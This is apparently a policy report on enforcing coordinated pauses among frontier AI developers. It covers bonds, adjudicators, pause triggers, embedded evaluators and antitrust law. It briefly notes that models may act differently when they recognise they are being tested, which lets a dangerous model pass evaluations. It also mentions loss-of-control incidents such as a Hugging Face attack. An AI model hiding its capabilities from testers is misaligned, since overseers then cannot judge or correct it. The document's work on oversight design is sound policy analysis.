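Gerber and Wichardt's paper is purely theoretical. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested a similar mechanism in the laboratory. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they decided how much to contribute to a public good. If enough of them joined, the agreement took effect, and members who complied got their deposits back.

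A later experiment by the same economists, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that agreements with refundable deposits could increase contributions without a strong regulator. The agreements remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much the public good would be worth. This is encouraging for AI developers, who don't know how much a delay would improve safety.

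Even deposits too small to deter cheating helped. Cherry and McEvoy think that paying in advance helped the participants coordinate. In the two-firm game, a bond of 0.5 wouldn't stop a selfish developer from collecting its extra point, but posting one would show that the developer took the agreement seriously. If the developers are in an assurance game, that signal may be enough. A bond this small would do little to restrain a developer that wanted to cheat from the start.

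Enforcement can itself be a burden. McEvoy (2008) reports experiments in which coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Overall contributions to the public good fell, partly because a stable coalition now needed more members and partly because many members cheated. Contributions rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join.

People with money at stake may also promise less. An economic experiment on climate agreements tested pledges, financial penalties and peer evaluation. Most participants joined and kept their pledges, but the pledges were not ambitious enough. Developers negotiating over a large bond would have a similar reason to prefer an easy commitment, such as a short delay they had already planned.

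### How large a bond Anthropic would need

Anthropic is a convenient example because it had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026. At that rate, its total revenue over six weeks would be about $9.3 billion. If Anthropic had promised to withhold a new model for those six weeks, this would be a high estimate of the extra sales it could make in that time by breaking the promise, because its existing models would have kept selling anyway.

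The gain in profit would be much smaller. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the third quarter. At that margin, $9.3 billion of revenue would yield about $1 billion of profit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter without such adjustments.

However, a late model can cost a company sales long after its release. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in one month, from $71 billion at the end of September. If all growth at that pace depended on new models, a six-week delay would leave annualised revenue $15 billion lower than it would otherwise have been, and Anthropic would lose about $14 billion in revenue over the 12 months from the start of the delay. The assumption is extreme, but Mowshowitz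 partly blames the third quarter's slower growth on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'.

Investors look further ahead than a year. At its listing, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, excluding stock options and similar securities, so a breach that raised its value by 1 percent would gain its shareholders about $11 billion.

| Measure of what Anthropic gains by cheating | Gain | Bond if half of all breaches come to light |
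|---|---|---|
| Adjusted profit on six weeks' revenue | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| All revenue for six weeks | $9.3 billion | $18.7 billion |
| A 1 percent rise in the company's value | $11 billion | $22 billion |
| Six weeks of lost growth, over a year | $14 billion | $28 billion |

Anthropic could afford any of the bonds in the table. According to the prospectus, it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and the largest bond would take about a fifth of that. Its share sale and a private placement then raised another $107.3 billion, a small amount of which was for existing shareholders. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion in spending commitments due in the 12 months after September, but revenue should cover much of that.

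Lodging the money would also be fairly cheap, because it can earn interest while the institution holds it. Mowshowitz estimates that investors want a return of around 8.5 percent on Anthropic's riskier debt. If the company borrowed $28 billion at that rate and the deposit earned 4 percent, a six-week deposit would cost it about $145 million in net interest. It could lose up to the full $28 billion if it broke its pledge.

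A bond fixed in dollars would go out of date. Six weeks' revenue was $8.2 billion at September's rate, so a bond based on that figure would have been 12 percent too small a month later. The contract could instead tie each signer's bond to its revenue, which would also account for differences in size. A bond that would deter a small developer might be far too small to deter Google, which might need a bond larger than the small developer could raise.

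All these estimates assume that a developer that cheats gains an ordinary commercial lead. If Anthropic believed that a breach would add 10 percentage points to its chance of winning a prize worth $5 trillion, cheating would be worth $500 billion, nearly four times its cash and short-term investments in June. It could not post a bond that large. Bonds are therefore much better suited to a delay of weeks or months in an ordinary product race than to a decision that might settle the whole contest.

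#### Shares and votes as collateral

A developer could post shares instead of cash as its bond. The shares would be worth more if a breach succeeded, so the penalty would grow with the temptation to breach. If a breach raises the company's value by 5 percent and the adjudicator catches half of all breaches, forfeiting about 9.5 percent of the company would cancel the average gain to its other shareholders, whether the company was worth $1 trillion or $5 trillion.

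Collateral that depends on a company's own finances can lose its value when the company has to pay. American mining law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but has allowed some of them to back this guarantee with little more than their own promise to pay. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, three of the largest, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 while relying on such promises. If an AI developer pledged its own shares as collateral, their value could likewise collapse after a breach that caused an accident.

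Forfeiting shares may also hurt the wrong people. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders jointly control a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. If Anthropic forfeited ordinary shares, the founders would lose money but keep control. A rule cancelling the Class F share's votes after a proven breach would put direct pressure on the people who decide whether to keep the pledge.

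### Who should get the money

The economist Oliver Williamson studied guarantees of this kind in 1983 and called them hostages. A good hostage is valuable to the giver but of little use to the holder. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to find an excuse to keep her. Cancelled votes would pass this test because nobody else receives them, while cash fails because the holder can spend it.

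If a developer's forfeited bond goes to a rival, the rival has a reason to make false accusations. Developer B gets a payoff of 3 when both developers hold back, but it gets 3 plus A's bond if it falsely persuades the adjudicator that A cheated.

Paying the forfeit to the rival makes it safer for each firm to hold back. If a forfeit of 1.5 points is certain to be collected and goes to a third party, such as a charity, A needs to be more than 80 percent confident that B will hold back. If the forfeit goes to the firm that held back, that firm scores 1.5 instead of 0, and the confidence each firm needs falls to 50 percent. If half goes to the rival and half to charity, the figure is about 71 percent. But if a forfeit of more than 3 points went entirely to the rival, B would be better off if A cheated than if both firms kept their word.

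Splitting the money is probably best if the adjudicator is reliable. If it isn't, the rivals should get nothing, because a scheme that rewards accusations could break down over a false one.

Developers could also deter cheating by owning one another's shares. When A cheats, it gains 1 point and B loses 3, so A would lose overall if it owned more than a third of B. Google already has a stake in Anthropic and was among the investors in its $26 billion private placement. But stakes of a third among direct competitors would create obvious problems, and Google's stake does not deter Anthropic from cheating Google.

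#### Courts and penalty clauses

Contract law limits how large a forfeit two companies can agree on. American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is reasonable compared with the loss the parties expected or the loss that occurred, and refuse to enforce one that mainly punishes. English courts are somewhat more lenient. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2015, they have enforced the sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, a company that challenges such a clause in a business contract must show that the clause was unreasonable when the parties signed.

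The size of an effective bond depends on what a developer gains by breaking its pledge, but courts usually look at what the victim loses. Doubling the bond because half of all breaches go undetected looks much like punishment.

In the two-firm game, the contract could avoid this problem by presenting the bond as compensation for B. A gains 1 point by cheating, but B's score falls from 3 to 0. A bond of 2 points is enough to deter A when the adjudicator catches half of all breaches, and it is still smaller than B's loss. Courts also tend to be more tolerant when the loss is hard to measure, as a rival's lost lead would be. The argument is much weaker if the money goes to a charity that suffered no loss.

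Lodging the money in advance helps in practice, because the developer has to sue to get it back, but the rule can still apply. In a 1993 case from Jamaica, the Privy Council in London ordered a bank to return a buyer's 25 percent deposit, minus any actual loss to the bank, because the deposit was unreasonably large.

The parties could instead draft the payment as a price, letting a developer release its model early if it pays $20 billion. Courts are more likely to enforce a price than a penalty, but a rich developer might then treat early release as something it can buy. A law that required bonds, as mining law does, would hold up better in court, since the rule against penalties applies to private contracts.

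### Punishing a breach with lost time

A developer in a race may care more about time than money. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a firm that breaks its pledge loses speed.

In the model, two firms race for a large prize. A firm that ignores safety saves the cost of precautions and, in the main example, works 1.5 times as fast, but it risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Two unsafe firms together earn more than two safe ones unless that risk is above one third, because they work faster. When the risk is between one third and about 78 percent, both firms would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

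Han and colleagues simulated races between two firms, each of which can offer beforehand to work safely. The pledge binds them only if both agree, and a firm that wanted an agreement but didn't get one works unsafely. This is very close to a rival-conditional pledge. The simulated population has 100 such firms, which copy whichever strategies do well. Some pledge honestly, some refuse to pledge, and some pledge and then cheat.

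When a cheat's partner punishes it in the main example, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe firm. If the punisher loses only 0.3 of its own speed, safe behaviour prevails through most of the range where it would otherwise fail. If the punisher loses its entire speed of 1, some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes the cheat, but weaker if the institution reduces the cheat's speed by only 0.5, which just cancels its advantage.

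Nobody punishes a firm that openly refuses to pledge. Refusing still gives it no advantage in the lower part of the dilemma range, because honest pledgers work unsafely whenever they meet a refuser. This supports a design in which signers punish one another for breaches but respond to a firm that won't sign only by dropping their own restraint.

Han and colleagues also praise voluntary pledges for leaving firms free to take risks when the chance of disaster is below one third, and regard blanket punishment in that range as over-regulation. This conclusion depends on counting only the firms' own earnings. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless firm's gains and harms nobody else. A one-in-three risk would be appalling if the system could kill bystanders. The model's 100 simulated players also choose strategies by imitation, unlike five real companies with lawyers and analysts. The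 model is therefore better evidence for the logic of conditional punishment than for any particular number.

The closest real equivalent to a speed penalty would be a loss of computing power. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. If the contracts let suppliers withhold capacity for 12 weeks after a proven breach of the pledge, Anthropic would lose far more time than it gained from a six-week head start. But Google competes with Anthropic, and both Google and Amazon own part of it, so neither would be a neutral enforcer.

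### Staff, customers and investors

Even without a formal penalty, a developer that breaks a pledge may lose employees. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. The State of AI reports that the company's reputation for safety had attracted him, and he thought its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. A mass walkout would hurt a developer far more than one resignation. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

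The same kind of revolt could also stop a developer from keeping its pledge. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who train frontier models have high status and valuable inside knowledge, which they could take to a rival that hadn't paused. Those paid partly in shares would lose money if a pause lowered the company's value. The post recommends giving employees early warning, other projects or several years of paid leave. One reader suggests paying them mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another suggests giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if work on new models stops.

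An employee who wants to keep building frontier models has less reason to leave a developer that has paused if every rival has paused too. A conditional pledge therefore partly solves the problem of losing employees, provided that developers outside the pledge aren't hiring.

Losing customers would also cost a developer money, but customers may not object to a breach that gives them a better model. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, and its revenue still grew by 47 percent between the second and third quarters. That was an open change of policy rather than a secret breach, and many other things affected sales, but it gives little reason to expect customers to enforce a pledge on their own. Customers could strengthen the deterrent by writing into their contracts a right to leave without charge after a breach. Anthropic, for example, has around 250 customers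 that each bring in at least $10 million a year, so together they account for at least $2.5 billion in annual revenue.

Damage to a company's reputation also spreads to its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A developer that caused such an incident by breaking its pledge would suffer only part of the harm, so the risk of that harm would deter it less than a bond of the same size.

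Securities law can punish a company for lying about its restraint. Under American law, a company that sells shares is liable for important false statements in its prospectus even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. For later statements, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and predictions that come with proper warnings get extra protection. It would therefore be dangerous for a company to claim falsely that it has lodged a $20 billion bond, while a statement that it expects to slow down if others do is a prediction and could get that protection.

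Anthropic has also protected itself against shareholder complaints about restraint. According to Tech Trenches, it warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

But a company doesn't commit fraud by changing its mind, as long as it meant what it said at the time. Investors who sue also have to show that they lost money, which they would struggle to do if breaking the pledge raised the share price. Securities law therefore gives rivals a reason to believe a listed developer when it says it has delayed a model or lodged a bond, but very little assurance that the delay will last.

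## Independent bodies that decide when restraint starts and ends

A bond deters cheating only if someone can be trusted to decide whether the developer who posted it has cheated. Someone must also decide whether a model is dangerous enough to start a pause, and whether it has become safe enough to end one. Developers have reasons to answer these questions wrongly. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, A gains a point by releasing while B holds back. If A is its own judge, it can gain that point by declaring its model safe, or by accusing B of breaking the pledge and treating its own duty as over.

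A developer that has fallen behind gains from any pause that stops the leaders, so it might exaggerate a danger to bring one about. An adjudicator with no stake in the decision is easier to believe, even if it is no better than the developers at judging the evidence.

### One failed test stops everyone

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a procedure for this. Both worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme has five steps:

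1. Developers or outside experts test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, probably with a third party overseeing the investigation.
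5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

The pause covers training and release. Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. Participants couldn't offer frontier models for download, because nobody can restrict access to those afterwards.

The third step reduces what a developer can lose by testing honestly. If only the developer that finds a danger has to stop, a thorough test could leave it with a score of 0 while its rival releases. If the discovery stops both developers, each scores 3.

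Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as a failed test and which models are "similar". If Anthropic's model failed a test of hacking ability, OpenAI would have reason to argue that its own model was too different to be affected. An adjudicator would also have to decide whether the two models were similar enough.

#### From public pressure to law

The scheme comes in four versions, which also carry different antitrust risks.

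| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

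Alaga and Schuett like voluntary pausing least, partly because a developer can run its own tests in a way that keeps the results below the danger threshold. A pausing agreement adds contractual penalties and an independent arbitrator for disputes. But if one of five developers had a model fail its tests and the other four voted on when to resume, each of the four would gain by restarting early and keeping the fifth stopped.

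They find the shared auditor especially promising. Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, so all of them face the same tests and thresholds. But developers may hesitate to give one body so much power, especially if it has to make subjective judgements that could lose them billions of dollars.

Their eventual goal is a legal requirement, the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision. But laws take time to pass, companies may lobby to weaken them, and regulators may not enforce them. Their interim suggestion is for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to require its members to commit to pausing.

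#### Objections to the scheme

Alaga and Schuett acknowledged that no empirical evidence yet supported the scheme's benefits. They also raised several objections themselves.

A leading developer could fake a test failure to trigger a pause and hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams. Developers could also train their models to pass the tests. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, but this makes the tests less transparent, so an auditor would have to publish its methods and results while withholding those questions.

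Some safety work makes models more capable, so a company could continue to advance while appearing to observe the pause. It could also release a different model from the one that the auditor tested. (Auditors can check for this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models or their answers to secret questions.)

Alaga and Schuett's defence of the scheme is weakest on China. They thought fears that Chinese companies would catch up were overblown, partly because those companies had less incentive to build frontier models. But by late 2026, Chinese models were only months behind American ones, so a repeated or long pause would need the kind of protection against outsiders described earlier.

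### Choosing a trigger

A good trigger tracks the danger that worries the signers and occurs before serious harm does. The signers also have to be able to agree on whether it has occurred, and none of them should be able to cause or avoid it at will.

A capability test tracks the danger most directly, but it can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often got access only shortly before release. Apollo sells monitoring tools and has since become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it. A test at the end of training can still trigger a delay in release, but testers need access to unfinished models to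 trigger a halt in training.

An incident is harder to dispute than a test score. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is close to the principle behind coordinated pausing. But an incident reveals a danger only after something has gone wrong, and a company that expects to stop work after reporting one has a reason not to report it.

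The signers would also need to define how serious an incident must be to trigger a pause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Stopping every developer after each of those incidents would have left little time for training, but a trigger that only counts catastrophes would be of little use.

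#### OpenAI's text-prediction score

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a trigger that developers could measure before they know what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends comparing models by how well they predict data during pretraining. The model reads a text that is new to it and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

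Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw at different scores. The middle column below converts each score into a typical probability (e to the power of minus the score). This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
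| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing problems in mathematics |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is the best argument for a general score, because a capability test can only find dangers someone thought to look for.

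He listed four problems with the measure, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their score.
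- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that floor, small improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

Progress outside pretraining is probably the most damaging omission for a pledge, because a developer could stop pretraining just short of an agreed limit and continue to make its model more dangerous by other means.

An adjudicator would need scores that are comparable across companies, because small differences matter. OpenAI's models began solving open problems at a score only 0.06 from the start of the unknown range, so an error of 0.03 in comparing two companies would be half that gap. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its scores on a fixed sample of its own code, which rivals presumably can't use, and no figures from other labs are available. An adjudicator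 could test every model on the same secret text and measure the score per character, since companies divide text into tokens of different lengths.

Outside experts have similar doubts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says the labs' scores are not directly comparable. It adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the perplexity score a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who isn't sure the score is right for pacing but prefers it to counting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently.

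The score therefore seems better suited to triggering an inspection than a pause. If a model's score dropped below 0.70, for example, its developer might have to let an adjudicator test the model before training continued.

### False alarms and second tests

When one failed test stops everyone, a small error rate can cause frequent pauses. Suppose five developers each test one new model per round. All five models are safe, but the test wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time. The chance that all five pass is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so at least one false alarm stops the developers in about 23 percent of rounds. With four rounds a year, they have a 36 percent chance of finishing the year without a false pause.

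The developers could agree to pause only if a model also fails a second, independent test. A safe model would then fail both tests 0.25 percent of the time, and a false pause would occur in about 1.2 percent of rounds. But the second test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. If each test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, only 64 percent will fail both.

| Rule | Rounds with a false pause, if all five models are safe | Dangerous models missed |
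|---|---|---|
| One test | 23% | 20% |
| Pause if a model fails both tests | 1.2% | 36% |
| Pause if a model fails either test | 40% | 4% |

If one model in 50 is dangerous, a model that fails a single test has only about a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, while a model that fails two tests has an 84 percent chance. Developers might well start to ignore alarms from a single test, a problem Alaga and Schuett compare to the boy who cried wolf.

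Developers could limit the damage from false alarms by responding in stages. When a model fails the first test, its developer alone might stop for two weeks while an outside body runs a second test, and the others would stop only if the model failed again. If a full pause lasts 13 weeks, each developer loses an average of almost three weeks per round to false pauses under a single-test rule, and about two days under the staged rule. The staged rule still misses 36 percent of dangerous models, unless investigators find something else during the two weeks.

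All these figures hold only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If a safe model that wrongly fails the first test has a 50 percent chance of failing the second, false pauses occur in about 12 percent of rounds. Shared mistakes can also hide real dangers. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dangerous model that recognises tests could pass both, and a third test of the same type wouldn't help. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaved during training and internal use.

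### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

Embedded evaluators are supposed to have access to such records. In Amodei's plan, they would also report incidents and help assess how a company trains its models. He called them the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

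The terms differ considerably between the two companies, as a comparison of METR's work at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI shows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, ongoing | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information freely | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to |
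| Publication | Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information | OpenAI may limit the evidence that Apollo publishes |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports, though it may remove customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details from them. METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

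OpenAI's programme drew more criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

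In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

If OpenAI had promised restraint, some of the restrictions would seriously limit what Apollo and Transluce could publish about whether it was keeping that promise. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's tip that a forbidden training run had begun would therefore be hard to use, although Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones a pledge on training or internal use would cover. It can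 still report those results to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The teams' small size is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people might be able to check one narrow promise. For example, METR's team at Anthropic would be well placed to confirm that the company had not started its delayed pretraining run, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe.

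METR now works inside two direct competitors and is closer than any other organisation to being the shared auditor Alaga and Schuett had in mind. In 2023, they thought METR, then called ARC Evals, was the only organisation that could do this. But its agreements with the two companies are separate. None of the published terms appears to let an evaluator start or end a pause, or tell one company to stop because another company's model failed.

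### Who pays, appoints and dismisses the adjudicator

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. It nevertheless funds Accenture's work directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

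Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. However, Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access. The two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if it is unpaid.

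There is good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke and gives a friendly auditor more room to be lenient, so the same reforms might matter even more for AI.

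Developers could copy much of this arrangement. All the signers would pay into one fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay an adjudicator appointed for a fixed term. If dismissing the adjudicator required four votes out of five, no single company could remove it after an unwelcome ruling. The contract should also prevent developers from suing the adjudicator over an honest mistake, since a small organisation could not survive a claim for billions of dollars.

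Money for a shared adjudicator would be easy to find. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which is less than eight hours of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a few organisations are qualified. A shared adjudicator would also attract thieves, because it would hold secrets from several companies. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

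### Rules for ending a pause

Developers are unlikely to sign an agreement to stop if they can't tell what would let them start again. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold for resuming work stricter than the danger threshold for stopping it. Suppose a developer must stop work on a model that scores 60 or more on a test of hacking ability, and the score can vary by a few points between attempts. If the pause ended as soon as the score fell below 60, a model that scored 61 could pass a repeat test without any change. Requiring a score below 45 would prevent this. The model should also have to pass new tests, because the developer may have learned how to get it past the original one.

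Pachocki's proposal includes a different condition for ending restraint. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would know in advance what to work on. But nobody knows how long the research will take, and if the milestone proved impossible to reach, the pause would become permanent.

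An expiry date avoids that risk but gives developers a reason to wait out the pause instead of fixing the problem. As a compromise, the adjudicator, instead of the signers, could renew the three-month pause suggested earlier, up to a fixed maximum, and publish its reasons. If the danger remained after that, developers would have to negotiate again or ask governments to intervene.

OpenAI has already had to decide when to resume training. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI's non-profit parent must answer for how the company handled the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly it resumed training after only partly fixing the problem. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments from it about such decisions. The group sees early signs that the non-profit is exercising too little oversight. The group criticizes the restructuring, but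 its complaint shows that giving a body formal authority over a restart is not enough if that body doesn't use it.

Restarting can be dangerous even when the adjudicator was right to allow it. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may keep improving their methods during a pause and then make a sudden leap when it ends. If six months of research makes computing power 50 percent more effective, a training run of the same size as before would achieve as much as a run 50 percent larger would have before the pause. The agreement could require the first runs after a pause to be smaller, with a test before each increase in size.

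The adjudicator also has to decide whether all developers restart together. If each developer can resume once its own model passes, all of them have a reason to do safety work quickly, but the first to pass gains a lead with the adjudicator's approval. If everyone has to wait for the slowest, a developer that is behind can prolong the pause by fixing its model slowly. The adjudicator could reduce both problems by letting everyone restart once most developers had passed, while keeping any model that still failed on hold.

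## Whether antitrust law allows such agreements

Under nearly every arrangement described so far, competitors would agree to hold back products they could otherwise sell. Such agreements are highly suspect under antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Even if developers agreed on the threshold, the bond and the adjudicator, their lawyers might still advise them not to sign.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

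Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must prove that separate companies agreed and that their agreement restrained trade unreasonably.

A court can infer an agreement from what the companies said and did, even if they signed nothing. But a company that merely copies a rival hasn't agreed to anything. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI then decides for its own reasons to delay one too, neither has broken this law.

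Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better or cheaper products. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Another is output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they make, develop or sell. A joint promise to withhold finished models for six months fits that description, and a joint delay in training may too.

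In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a college sports association's limits on how many football games its members could televise. It said that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se because they are so likely to harm competition, but it applied the rule of reason in this case because colleges can't stage a football season without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would have trouble claiming the same leniency, because each can build and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation.

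Courts may not count safety as a benefit even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that competition endangered the public.

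The case for joint restraint in AI is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument, because both start from the claim that competition makes careful people cut corners. But the engineers' rule covered every project, dangerous or not, whereas developers could limit a pause to models that fail a test. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause of this kind, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies.

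Courts also usually apply the rule of reason to an industry's product safety standards. An agreement not to release a model until it passes a test looks more like such a standard than an agreement not to release one before June. But LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* finds that when the Supreme Court has applied the rule of reason to professional bodies' rules, one condition has been that the rules don't directly affect price or output. A pause directly affects output, so developers couldn't count on this gentler treatment.

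### Credible terms as proof of an agreement

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that the features that make a pause more likely to hold also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In such a pause, developers commit to stopping, notify one another of failed tests, verify that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats. If they exchange training records to show that they have stopped, for example, the records are also evidence that they agreed to stop.

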